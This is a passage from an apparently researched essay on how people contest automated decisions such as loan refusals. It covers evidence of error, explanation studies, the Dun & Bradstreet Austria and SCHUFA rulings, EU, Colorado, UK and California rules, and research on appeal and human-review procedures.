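The second kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Building a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start its training. A bank that repeated the process with different choices would get models that are about as accurate overall but disagree about some applicants. Suppose it builds ten models, and three would approve an applicant while seven would refuse her. Whichever decision is right, at least three of the models are wrong about her. If the ten are representative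 of the models the bank could have built, a model picked at random from those has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

An applicant could learn from such a figure that her refusal was partly luck, but not that it was probably wrong, because the smaller of the two shares is never more than half. The calculation also assumes that the facts are correct. If all ten models refused Daniel at £2,400, their agreement would make a decision based on a clerical error look very safe.

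The third kind is a relevant fact missing from the model's input. A student whose essay was flagged by cheating-detection software might have handwritten notes and early drafts of it. Or suppose Daniel really did earn £2,400 but had signed a contract for a job paying £4,200, and the application form had no place to mention it. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more evidence can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the model makes the best possible use of it.

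In practice the bank probably has no model that takes signed contracts into account, so Daniel would have to persuade somebody that his new job makes enough of a difference. Other errors can't be shown with any evidence available when the bank decides. For example, the bank might refuse a person who seems to have no prospect of repaying, but who later wins the lottery and would have been able to repay in full.

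These arguments concern decisions that depend on a prediction or on hidden facts, and they take the decision maker's aims as given. They would have been little help to Danielle Johnson, the dinner lady on Universal Credit, who had to show that the rule itself was unlawful.

### How much evidence a person should need

Huang and Grote agree that counterfactual explanations are a poor way to find wrong data. In one of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank told her what ratio she needed, she could work out that hers was already low enough and spot the error. But a refusal usually has many true counterfactuals, and the bank might give her a different one, such as that it would have approved a smaller loan. Huang and Grote say it would be easier and more reliable for the bank to check her record with her.

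However, Huang and Grote set a lower standard of evidence than Freiesleben and colleagues, who ask what should be enough to overturn a decision. Huang and Grote require only a serious possibility of error, which they think should be enough to get the decision reviewed. By that standard, the applicant who should have asked for 1,382 might have a case. Freiesleben and colleagues also accept that a nearby error can be a starting point, so the two papers disagree less than it first appears. The lower standard seems more suitable for people like Daniel, who need someone to look at the file before they can prove anything.

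Huang and Grote also accept discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside, as a reason to contest a decision. A counterfactual such as "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview" is useless as advice, but it may be all a rejected applicant needs to demand a review. Finding such a counterfactual is difficult because discrimination can depend on a combination of characteristics. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, yet accept her if both were. Two characteristics give three combinations to check, and ten give 1,023, even if each has only two possible values.

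In another example, a model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation he gets is that his risk would be lower if he ate meat. The model has learned that vegans often get too little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder, and his body has too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. The explanation helps because he can see from it which assumption to challenge. He still has to know a good deal about nutrition and his own illness to recognize the error, and many patients wouldn't know enough.

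The papers also differ in what they assume about the decision maker. Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume that it wants to decide correctly and will change its mind when it sees good evidence. Huang and Grote assume that the decision maker and the person affected have opposing interests, so an organisation may pick whichever true explanation suits it best. Other philosophers call this "explanation hacking". For example, an employer that had held an applicant's race against him could truthfully tell him that he would have got the job with a PhD.

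The better assumption depends on the case. A bank loses interest payments when it refuses a reliable borrower, so it has some reason to get Daniel's income right. The Australian government had much less reason to look for mistakes in debts it was collecting, and it kept averaging incomes long after the tribunal began ruling against it.

Huang and Grote want people to choose for themselves which changes to test, partly to prevent this kind of selection. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar access to the model. The number of tests would have to be limited, because enough answers could reveal how the model works or expose other people's data. A person with only a few tries may waste them, so Huang and Grote suggest that a case worker could help her choose.

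### What people say about explanations

Both of those papers work out what explanations could achieve in principle. Studies with people have mostly asked which explanations they like or how fair a decision seems. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), researchers gave 325 people one of four styles of explanation, or none, for decisions such as a refused loan, and asked how just the decisions were. According to a later summary in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023), when people saw only one style, differences between the cases obscured any differences between the styles.

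Yurrita and colleagues first showed 58 people five explanations of a refused home loan and asked which two would best help the applicant contest it. The most popular, with 29% of the choices, combined a counterfactual with a list showing how much each factor had counted for or against the applicant. The list alone got 21% and the counterfactual alone 17%. None of the five was simply a copy of the applicant's recorded details, which would have helped Daniel most. When asked what they themselves would contest, 28 people mentioned the factors or their weights, and ten mentioned the use of AI.

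In the main experiment, 267 people read about Kim, whose online loan application had failed. The researchers varied whether the story included the combined explanation, whether a bank employee checked cases where the software's decision was uncertain, whether Kim could contest the refusal, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

The explanation made people rate the information Kim received as fairer, and the right to contest made them rate the process as fairer. Neither the employee's involvement nor the purpose of the loan had a detectable effect on fairness ratings. There was no sign that people valued the right to contest more when they had also seen an explanation.

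People still didn't think Kim had much of a say. On a scale from -3 to 3, they rated Kim's chance to express a view at -1.84 when there was no way to contest the refusal, and at -0.81 when Kim could object and send more information to the same system. An additional analysis suggested that explanations made the biggest difference to people who knew little about AI.

All of these results concern participants' attitudes towards somebody else's refusal. The story didn't say that any of Kim's details were wrong, so participants had no error to find. An explanation that made the bank seem more open could have raised the ratings just as much if Kim's income had been recorded wrongly.

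In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied what people would want to know if the decision were about them. They interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to visitors, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. Each read a realistic but fictional letter saying that the city had found their home to be an illegal holiday rental and warning of a penalty of up to €21,750. Amsterdam had designed a system to help staff decide which reports of illegal rentals to investigate, but had not put it into use as of January 2024.

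Participants then saw an information sheet about the system that listed the factors that had raised their risk score. The street counted for 3.87, an anonymous report for 2.5 and the number of rooms for 0.61. Everybody most wanted to know why the system had picked them out, and the list didn't explain that to their satisfaction. One said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed."

The list only explained why the model had produced a high score. A person can't dispute which street she lives on, and the weight the model gave her street doesn't tell her whether the city thinks she lacks a permit or has let her home for too long. With more expertise, she might notice that nothing on the list is evidence of a paying guest. That would be a strong objection, but people had to think of it without help from the sheet.

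What participants wanted to contest depended on what they thought had happened. Those who imagined they had broken the rules would accept a warning if the city gave good reasons. Those who imagined having a licence could simply show it. Some began to question the system itself only when they imagined they hadn't rented out their home at all, which would be hard to prove.

The information participants wanted also depended on how much they knew about AI. Those who knew little mostly had no interest in how the system worked, because they didn't see how they could use the information. Those with moderate knowledge asked about the data and possible bias. People who had worked on fairness in AI were also ready to challenge the model's weights and the way the city had developed it. This is some evidence that beliefs about a system affect which errors people look for, though it comes from a few interviews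 about an imagined letter. Almost all the participants wanted information that was easy to understand, and one suggested starting with a diagram of the case and putting the details at the end.

### Explanations that make mistakes look right

It is hard to find experiments that give people different explanations and ask them to spot or appeal a wrong decision about themselves. In the closest ones, people judge a model's output or use its advice.

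*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports a study in which 165 people judged a program that classifies images. Some saw only its answers, while others also saw examples meant to explain them. The examples made wrong answers seem more correct but barely changed how people rated right ones. Perhaps a similar-looking image made the program's mistake seem reasonable. A refused borrower might react the same way if a bank showed her a similar applicant who had defaulted, especially if the two were similar only because of an error in her file.

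An explanation can also have the opposite effect. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested explanations designed to make an AI's mistakes as easy as possible to see. People followed the AI's wrong advice less often with these than with explanations that made the mistakes less obvious. Only 31 people saw the new explanations, in two small groups, and the researchers described the experiment as exploratory. Still, the result fits Daniel's case, where a line stating his recorded income would make the mistake obvious but a true sentence about earning more would not.

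The explanations people like best may not be the ones that help them most. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), people using a model's predictions did better at their task with counterfactuals, but they were most satisfied with rule-based explanations, which they also found easiest to understand. A bank that chose its refusal letter by customer preference could easily choose a less helpful version.

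It is also hard to find evidence on whether an empty explanation, such as "your application did not meet our criteria", reassures people a system has refused. The placebo controls that made people more satisfied with their news feeds suggest it might. But in Wang and colleagues' experiment, workers who read about how an algorithm had been built didn't think it much fairer.

A drop in appeals wouldn't show whether an explanation helps people find errors, because a good explanation can also persuade people not to appeal. In interviews for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), one American said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Another pointed out that an explanation might show you there was no reason to appeal. If a bank's new letter halves the number of complaints, it may have answered people's questions or merely discouraged them from complaining. To tell which, researchers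 would need to know which refusals were wrong and compare appeals against those refusals with appeals against the correct ones.

### When people live up to a wrong score

Telling people their score can also change how they behave. Bauer and Gill (2023) tested this in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* with 566 people who played the borrower in a game for real money. An investor has 10 units, worth 10 cents each, and can keep them or hand them all to the borrower. The units triple to 30 if handed over, and the borrower decides how many to give back.

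Before the game, borrowers filled in a questionnaire. A model used some of the answers to predict whether each person would repay more than 10 units, and it had been right 63% of the time in earlier tests. Borrowers said how much they would repay under each possible prediction before they learned which one was theirs. Other groups got no prediction or one based on human experts' judgment.

Borrowers who got no prediction repaid 12.15 units on average. When the model predicted that they would repay more than 10, and the investor had seen the prediction, they repaid 13.45. When it predicted 10 or less and the investor had trusted them anyway, they repaid only 9.13, which left the investor with a loss. Even when the investor hadn't seen the prediction, borrowers repaid more after a high prediction (13.22) and less after a low one (10.45) than those who got none.

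The shift occurred mainly when the prediction was wrong about the person. Bauer and Gill used a separate survey question to identify people who tend to return favours. These people repaid 13.73 without a prediction, but 9.49 when the investor had seen a prediction that they would repay little. People less inclined to return favours went from 9.41 to 12.46 when the prediction was more favourable.

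Borrowers seem to have changed their minds about what the investor expected. They thought the investor was hoping for about 12.6 units when there was no prediction, but about 5.8 when the investor had seen a low prediction and gone ahead. Bauer and Gill suggest that the prediction gave people a starting point for judging what was normal, and that the investor's decision to ignore it gave them an excuse to be selfish. This second effect didn't appear when the prediction came from human experts.

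The experiment measured what people did, which is unusual in this field, but participants couldn't dispute the prediction and had little reason to, since they were getting the money. They also considered both predictions one after the other, which may have exaggerated the difference between the two. The survey question was a rough guide to people's real tendencies, as it correctly sorted only 63% of borrowers who got no prediction.

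If people do the same with real loans, telling a borrower about a wrong prediction could make it come true and hide the error. Suppose a bank lends to a reliable borrower but tells him that its model expected him to default. If he then takes repayment less seriously and falls behind, the prediction will look correct in the bank's records.

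## Legal rights to an explanation and a review: the Dun and Bradstreet Austria case and after

Daniel would spot the swapped digits if he saw the income his bank had recorded, but the bank might not show it to him. In the European Union, people can demand an explanation of some automated decisions about them. The leading case on what that explanation must contain began with a phone contract costing €10 a month.

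A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, appeared to entitle her to an answer. Article 15 lets people ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them and, if it makes certain automated decisions, for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

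### Five years after winning

According to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain. The company challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that the details were a trade secret. The company had told CK her score and said that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". On 23 October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that this wasn't enough for her to understand the score, and that the company had broken the law.

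The decision was final, but CK still got no explanation. She asked Vienna's city council to enforce the decision, and the council refused. It said the company had explained enough, although the company had told her nothing new since the decision. She then took the council to Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. In February 2022 the court referred the legal questions to the CJEU, which paused the case for 14 months while it decided a similar one from Germany. The CJEU ruled on CK's case on 27 February 2025.

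By then the dispute had gone through a data protection authority, a city council and three courts, none of which considered whether CK should have had the contract. She had started three of the proceedings herself: the complaint, the request for enforcement and the action against the council. Five years and four months had passed since her win in 2019, and over that time the phone contract would have cost her about €640. The case then went back to Vienna, because the CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

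Other companies may well answer such requests without a legal dispute, and this case took so long partly because it raised questions the CJEU hadn't yet settled. But few people would persist for five years over €10 a month, however well they understood credit scoring.

The information CK did receive was also misleading. The company showed her a score that indicated very good credit, although it had rated her a poor risk in its assessment for the phone operator. Someone who saw a good score after a refusal could reasonably conclude that the operator had turned her down for some other reason, and stop asking about the software.

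### What the company has to explain

The CJEU ruled that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to get the result. The explanation has to be short and clear enough for the person to understand which of their data the company used and how. A company can't refuse to give one on the grounds that its calculations are complicated. If the Vienna court found that the score Dun & Bradstreet showed CK differed from the one used to refuse her, the company also had to explain why.

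The expert in Vienna had wanted CK to have much more: her data, the formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which people got the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account. The CJEU didn't adopt these proposals. It held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because most people couldn't follow either. CK would have needed her own expert to learn anything from the formula.

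The CJEU suggested that a company might instead say how far different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation could leave Daniel unaware that his bank had recorded the wrong income. But the CJEU pointed out that people have a separate right under Article 15 to see their data and check that it is correct. Daniel would therefore do better to ask for a copy of his data than to ask why the bank refused him, though most people would think of asking why.

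*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* argues that EU law already gives people some rights to the kinds of evidence that should overturn a decision. The ruling supports this for evidence that a decision relied on wrong facts. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether equally good models would have produced different decisions about her, because a company only has to explain the procedure it applied.

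Austrian law had generally denied people access to information if it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU also ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims a secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The person may still never see the information, and would then have to rely on an official to check it for her.

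### When a score counts as a decision

The phone operator refused CK, but another company had done the calculation. This arrangement is common in lending, and it could leave a person with nobody to hold responsible. The scoring company can say it only supplied a number, and the lender can say it doesn't know how the number was produced.

The German case that delayed CK's, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), was about this problem. It is usually called SCHUFA, after the credit company involved. The CJEU had to decide whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision. According to the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog (2023), this was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR.

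Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

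The CJEU held that a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it (as quoted by the law firm Michalsons) when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether an exemption in German law still allowed the scoring.

People can therefore take their questions to the company that calculated the score. But an applicant can't see how strongly a lender relied on it. Article 22 probably applies if a bank employee always follows the score, but it may not if the employee also looks at her payslips and makes a real choice. The lender's letter to her might be the same in either case. The Uber drivers in Amsterdam needed a court to establish that the staff who had supposedly reviewed their cases did little.

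### Article 86 and the postponed rules on AI

The *EU AI Act* fills part of this gap. Its Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain "high-risk" AI systems, even if a person makes the final choice. High-risk uses include employment, education and access to essential services. The person affected can get an explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't give them a right to have the decision reviewed, so they have to rely on other law for that.

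It also applies only if the person considers that the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, so her own view of what happened is part of the legal test. Ruth might see a refused car loan as a nuisance and never connect it with fundamental rights. Her bank's software, which compares two figures, may not count as AI anyway.

The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments the European Union published that July, left Article 86 unchanged but postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk, along with the main duties for those systems. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the Future of Privacy Forum, gives the new date for systems used in areas such as hiring and essential services as 2 December 2027. At the end of 2026, Article 86 is therefore in force, but an employer could argue that no hiring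 system is legally high-risk until the new date, and that it owes nobody an explanation before then.

If a high-risk system is already in use when the postponed rules start to apply, the amended Act covers it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A job applicant rejected in 2028 by software that the employer installed in 2026 and never redesigned might therefore have no right under Article 86, and she is unlikely to know when the software was installed.

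### Colorado, Britain and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), is due to apply from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and public benefits.

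Some of its duties are owed to everyone. An organisation must give notice that it uses such technology, though a prominent link or sign is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation must, within 30 days, send her a plain description of the decision and the technology's part in it, and tell her what rights she has. It must do this even if she doesn't suspect anything.

She has to ask for everything else, which means having wrong data corrected and getting a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, and must look at the underlying evidence and not simply defer to the software. These requirements are demanding, but a company could argue that reviewing small refusals so carefully costs too much.

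Suppose Ruth lived in Colorado. Her bank would have to tell her that software had played a part in the refusal, which its actual message did not. If she asked, she would learn what types of data the bank had used and where they came from. But "income, from your payslip" would sound correct to her, so she would have to make a further request for the data itself to see the missing zero.

The law would help an applicant less if her data was right but the forecast about her was wrong, because organisations don't have to correct scores or predictions. She would have to persuade a reviewer. The law also exempts fraud prevention technology, so it might not cover people like those MiDAS accused. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so Ruth couldn't sue under it if the bank ignored her request.

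Britain has kept the right to a review while making automated decisions easier to use. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the British version of the GDPR. Organisations can now make most types of significant decision without meaningful human involvement, with tighter limits if they use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must give people information about these decisions and let them respond, get human intervention and contest the result.

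California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 that apply to businesses from January 2027. A business that uses automated technology to replace human judgment in significant decisions must notify people beforehand and explain its use of the technology to those who ask. It generally has to let them opt out, but in many cases it can instead offer an appeal to a person with authority to change the decision. To opt out, people have to predict that the software will produce a bad decision, but they can appeal after they have received one.

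### Knowing that there is something to ask

Nearly all these rights depend on a request, and a person makes one only if she knows that a machine was involved, suspects a mistake and thinks it worth asking. The GDPR does require organisations to tell people about automated decisions unprompted, but when a company collects data directly from a customer, that information tends to come with the application, before she has been refused anything. The Indian borrowers who clicked "agree" without reading would have learned nothing from a notice at that stage. Colorado's letter comes after the refusal, when the customer has a reason to read it.

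Even a well-timed letter may not change what she believes. Ruth's neighbour already knew that the bank used a model, and he went home because he thought he couldn't argue with statistics. In the EU he might have a legal right to contest the decision. A letter that says "you can ask an employee to change this decision" would contradict his theory more directly than an explanation of how the model works, but none of the laws guarantees that he would believe it.

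Figures on how often people use these rights are hard to find. Interpreting a count of requests would also require knowing how many automated refusals there were and how many of them organisations reversed. Researchers have studied American credit disputes much more thoroughly.

### Individual rights or system-wide oversight

Because so much depends on the person asking, some lawmakers have preferred to regulate the systems through audits and risk assessments. In 2021, the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued for an individual right to contest automated decisions. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises their argument that people have long been able to challenge official decisions that harm them, and that extending this to algorithms protects fairness and consistency, corrects errors and makes the system more legitimate.

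Kaminski and Urban also distinguish between rights whose details the law specifies, such as deadlines and what a notice must contain, and rights that it merely announces. Article 22 of the GDPR is close to the second type, because it gives people a right to contest a decision but doesn't specify how. Article 12 normally gives an organisation a month to respond to a request, and up to two more for a complex one if it tells the person within the first month. But neither article specifies how the organisation should reconsider its decision, whereas American law requires a credit bureau to delete a disputed item that nobody can verify.

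Perhaps the best argument for individual rights is that only the person affected knows certain facts. An inspector who tested the software at Ruth's bank would find that it compared income with repayments correctly. He might check a sample of payslips and discover that staff often mistype the figures, but he would correct Ruth's figure only if her payslip was in the sample.

Oversight works better than individual review when the rule itself is faulty. Suppose a lender's software wrongly refuses 500 people a year because of where they live. If five of them ask for a review and win, the other 495 still have no loan. Someone who examined the rule could help them all, including those who had blamed themselves. Robodebt followed much the same pattern. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* also argues that the organisation should have to show that its decision was fair, rather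 than the person having to prove it unfair.

Colorado has moved in the opposite direction. Businesses criticized the risk management duties and impact assessments in its 2024 law, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and the new law relies on disclosure and individual rights. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law also drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, but it is the kind of error a rejected applicant is least able to find on her own, because she can rarely see how the software treated anyone else.

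Oversight also depends on someone carrying it out. The amended AI Act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents about AI systems when they need them for their work, even if no one has complained. But they get the documents through national supervisors, and the Future of Privacy Forum found in 2026 that several countries had yet to appoint theirs. New York City had a department to enforce its hiring law, but the department missed most of the possible violations that state auditors found.

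The two approaches can also support each other, as they did after CK's case. Twelve days after the CJEU's ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), advised the credit agencies' trade body on what people can demand to know about their scores. If the agencies follow that advice, other customers could get a proper explanation the first time they ask.

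## Which appeal and review procedures people use and trust

A right to contest a decision does not specify how the organisation should hear the objection. Ruth's bank could have an employee reopen her file, let her explain the problem in writing, or run the software again. Much of the research on these procedures concerns social media platforms, which remove posts and suspend accounts in large numbers.

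### Appealing to a company that "does what it wants"

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, ran a large online experiment on how people experience contesting Facebook's moderation. They compared several forms of appeal with having no appeal, measuring how fair, accountable and trustworthy people thought the decisions were and how much control people felt they had. None of the forms of appeal did better on these measures than having no appeal.

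All of these measures are attitudes, so the appeals might still have helped people get decisions reversed. But the result is surprising, because a chance to object is expected to make a decision seem fairer. The participants' written appeals help explain it. Participants disputed the decision, but they also questioned whether Facebook should moderate content, whether software should do the job, and why enforcement was so inconsistent. An employee who rereads one post can restore it but can't settle the broader complaints.

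The remark in the paper's title is a folk theory about the company rather than its software. Ruth's neighbour, who thinks he can't argue with statistics, might change his mind if he learned that an employee could overrule the model. But someone who thinks the company does what it wants will expect the employee to do what the company wants, so a human reviewer gives her no more reason to appeal than a machine would.

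She may also be partly right. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* describes many ordinary users as permanently disabled by automated systems, generally with no direct access to human review. According to Appeals Centre Europe, platforms often stick with their original decision when a user appeals. (The centre settles disputes between users and platforms, so it has an interest in pointing this out.)

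In the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, by contrast, people rated the process as fairer when the applicant could contest the refusal. Perhaps people expect less of Facebook than of an unnamed bank. The studies also measured different things. The loan experiment tested whether a right to contest makes the whole process seem fairer, and people can value that right without thinking any better of the decision.

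### One account restored, the rule unchanged

Facebook once required people to use their real names, and its software suspended Native Americans with last names like Lone Hill or Brown Eyes. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes the case of Lance Brown Eyes, who had a good idea of why Facebook had suspended him. He appealed and got his account back. "They let me change my name back, but what about you," he asked in The Washington Post. Many others appealed too, but Facebook changed the process only after the community went to the press.

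Brown Eyes noticed the error, blamed the right company and won, but his correct folk theory helped nobody else. The early tribunal rulings on Robodebt likewise helped only the people who had brought the cases. A better appeal form would have helped more people recover their accounts one at a time, but the software would have kept suspending others with similar names.

In June 2020, Vaccaro and colleagues held nine online workshops to learn what users would build instead. The 33 participants came from groups that moderation had harmed: people of color, LGBTQ+ people and artists. Two-thirds had experienced moderation themselves or heard about it from a friend. The participants' designs mostly aimed to add representation, improve communication and treat users with compassion.

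One case they discussed shows why speed matters. A man had shouted a racist insult at Francie Latour's two young sons in a grocery shop, and she repeated his words in a Facebook post about it. Facebook deleted the post within 20 minutes, when only two friends had replied. If a reviewer had restored it a week later, it would have been too late for the support she wanted from her friends that day.

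In interviews by Yurrita and colleagues, people who imagined receiving a warning about an illegal holiday rental wanted more than a form to send in. They hoped for support from the city and from others who had received the same warning, and they wanted to know who was responsible for the decision. Contact with others in the same position would be especially useful when the rule is at fault. For example, a woman with a Native American name whose account is suspended may suspect her own mistake until she learns that many other people with Native American names have been suspended too.

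### Why people want a human reviewer

In a 2022 study by Lyons and colleagues of how organisations should review an algorithm's decision, people preferred review by a human, a chance to take part, and a quick result. The study used conjoint analysis, which estimates how much each feature matters to people from the choices they make between bundles of features. For example, a participant might choose between a human reviewer who takes weeks and a machine that answers at once.

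An organisation can't easily provide all three, because employees who listen to people take longer than software. Participants in the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues also saw a tension between involving humans and deciding on time. Whether speed or human involvement matters more probably depends on the decision. Someone whose rent is due may prefer a fast answer from a machine, while someone accused of fraud may be willing to wait for a person who will listen.

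Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, tested the theory that people prefer human review because they want to improve their chances of getting the result they hope for and think a person is easier to influence than an algorithm. In their online study, people who generally wanted more control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Participants valued interaction with the reviewer because it let them influence the review and make sure the reviewer understood them.

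The results fit the theory, though people who like control may have other reasons for disliking machines. For example, participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, a qualitative study in four countries, thought AI would be less flexible and less compassionate than a human, which would matter even to someone who didn't expect to win.

The belief that a human reviewer can be persuaded is itself a folk theory, and it could encourage people to appeal. Ruth would be more likely to call the bank if she expected a person to answer. But an applicant whom the bank was right to refuse would also like a reviewer he could persuade. People's preference for a human therefore shows which reviewer they expect to be sympathetic, but it is weak evidence of which one would find the missing zero.

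People may also care more about the outcome than about who decides. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed US Facebook users a series of moderation decisions, each randomly described as made by paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants considered the expert panels more legitimate than the algorithms or the juries, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that whether an algorithm passed or failed workers strongly affected how fair they considered it.

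### A human who decides and a human who supervises

Involving a person in an automated decision doesn't always make the process seem fairer. Fairness ratings showed no detectable difference when staff checked the algorithm in Wang and colleagues' experiment, or when an employee was involved in Kim's bank case. An additional analysis of the bank case indicated that the employee's involvement may have made the process seem less consistent and more open to bias.

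Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, got a clearer result by giving the human a bigger role. They began with the same 21 interviews about illegal holiday rentals. Thirteen people thought AI would be good at processing data, for instance when screening neighbors' reports, and eight expected civil servants to correct its errors. One said a city's database could be out of date, so "There has to be someone checking."

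The researchers then recruited 223 people online for an experiment. Some read that an AI system would flag suspicious properties and a civil servant would decide, using their own judgment, whether to send the owner a warning. Others read that the AI would decide alone. On a seven-point scale, people rated the process about 1.25 points fairer when the civil servant decided. They also thought the decision maker was more capable, more principled and kinder.

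Participants gave both decision makers negative ratings for goodwill towards owners. On a scale from -3 to 3, they rated the AI alone at -1.68 and the AI and civil servant together at -0.49. The researchers suggest the ratings may have been low because people can't take their business elsewhere when a city treats them badly, or because participants found the warning too harsh. Participants who thought the decision maker capable and principled tended to call the process fair, but goodwill made no significant difference once the researchers had accounted for those two qualities. Participants answered all these questions in one sitting, however, so some may have given high or low marks throughout.

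Yurrita and colleagues think their result differs from the earlier ones because their civil servant made the decision, whereas the humans in those experiments only oversaw a machine. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in setting and in what they measured. Another of their findings suggests that researchers shouldn't rely on interviews alone. Twenty of the 21 people interviewed cared how the system reached its result and wanted to know which rule the owner had broken. In the experiment, however, people on average considered the decision maker no more principled when the system checked conditions than when it calculated a probability.

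People who agreed with the city's holiday rental policy also rated the decision maker as slightly more principled. The Facebook users who objected to moderation itself seem to have similarly judged the procedure partly by its purpose.

The civil servant in this experiment acted before the warning went out, so it tested a way of making decisions rather than reviewing them. Yurrita and colleagues argue that if people already think the decision maker is incapable, improving the appeal may do little to make the process seem fair to them, and the organisation should change who decides. That may be good advice for a city that wants people to accept its warnings, but it would be less useful to Ruth, because a capable and principled loan officer at her bank could still rely on the mistyped £230.

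It is also easy to claim that a human makes the decision. Participants who read about a civil servant's judgment have to trust that a person made it, just as Uber's drivers had to trust the company's claim of human involvement until they went to court.

### Popular reviewers can make worse decisions

People may favor a procedure that corrects fewer errors, which is the strongest reason to doubt these preferences as a guide. In an experiment reported in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2023) found that people made more use of an algorithm's recommendations when a human monitor could adjust them, but the adjustments made the final decisions worse. They also cite research showing that people sometimes ignore good recommendations and sometimes follow bad ones.

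A reviewer who hears appeals is in a slightly different position from a monitor. Ruth's payslip gives the reviewer a fact that the software didn't have, and comparing £2,300 with £230 takes no special judgment. The finding is more worrying for prediction errors. If a bank's model has the right facts about an applicant and forecasts that he will default, a reviewer who approves the loan because he seems honest may be making a worse forecast. For rule errors, the reviewer's judgment may not matter, because she often has no power to set the rule aside.

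Suppose 100 people appeal against refused loans, and 20 of the refusals were wrong. One reviewer approves only the 20 wrongly refused loans. A more lenient reviewer approves 60 loans, including 15 of those 20. The lenient reviewer will have 60 grateful customers and probably better fairness ratings, but she has left five mistakes uncorrected and approved 45 loans that the bank had good reason to refuse.

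For this reason, neither a high reversal rate nor a high satisfaction rate shows that an appeal procedure is accurate. To find out, someone has to check the reviewed cases against the facts. A reviewer who always agrees with the software is also a risk, because she will correct none of its errors, even if she listens politely.

Dong and colleagues found that a right of appeal to a public servant made no significant difference to people's willingness to let AI decide benefit claims. This is another reason to be cautious about stated preferences for human review, since people who express them can still give it little weight when they compare whole systems.

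### What gets people to act

It is hard to find field experiments that vary the appeal procedure for an automated decision and count the appeals or reversals that follow. Such a trial would be simple to design. An agency could send half its refusals with the usual instructions and half with an appeal form already filled in, then compare how many people appealed and how many appeals succeeded.

Trials in benefits administration offer some indirect evidence, although they involved no AI and measured claims rather than appeals. The economists Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli worked with the US tax agency to write to 35,050 people who hadn't claimed a tax credit for low earners, despite an earlier notice. A second letter alone led many to claim, and more did so when the letter was simpler or prominently stated how much money was available. Attempts to reduce stigma or worry about audits made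 no difference.

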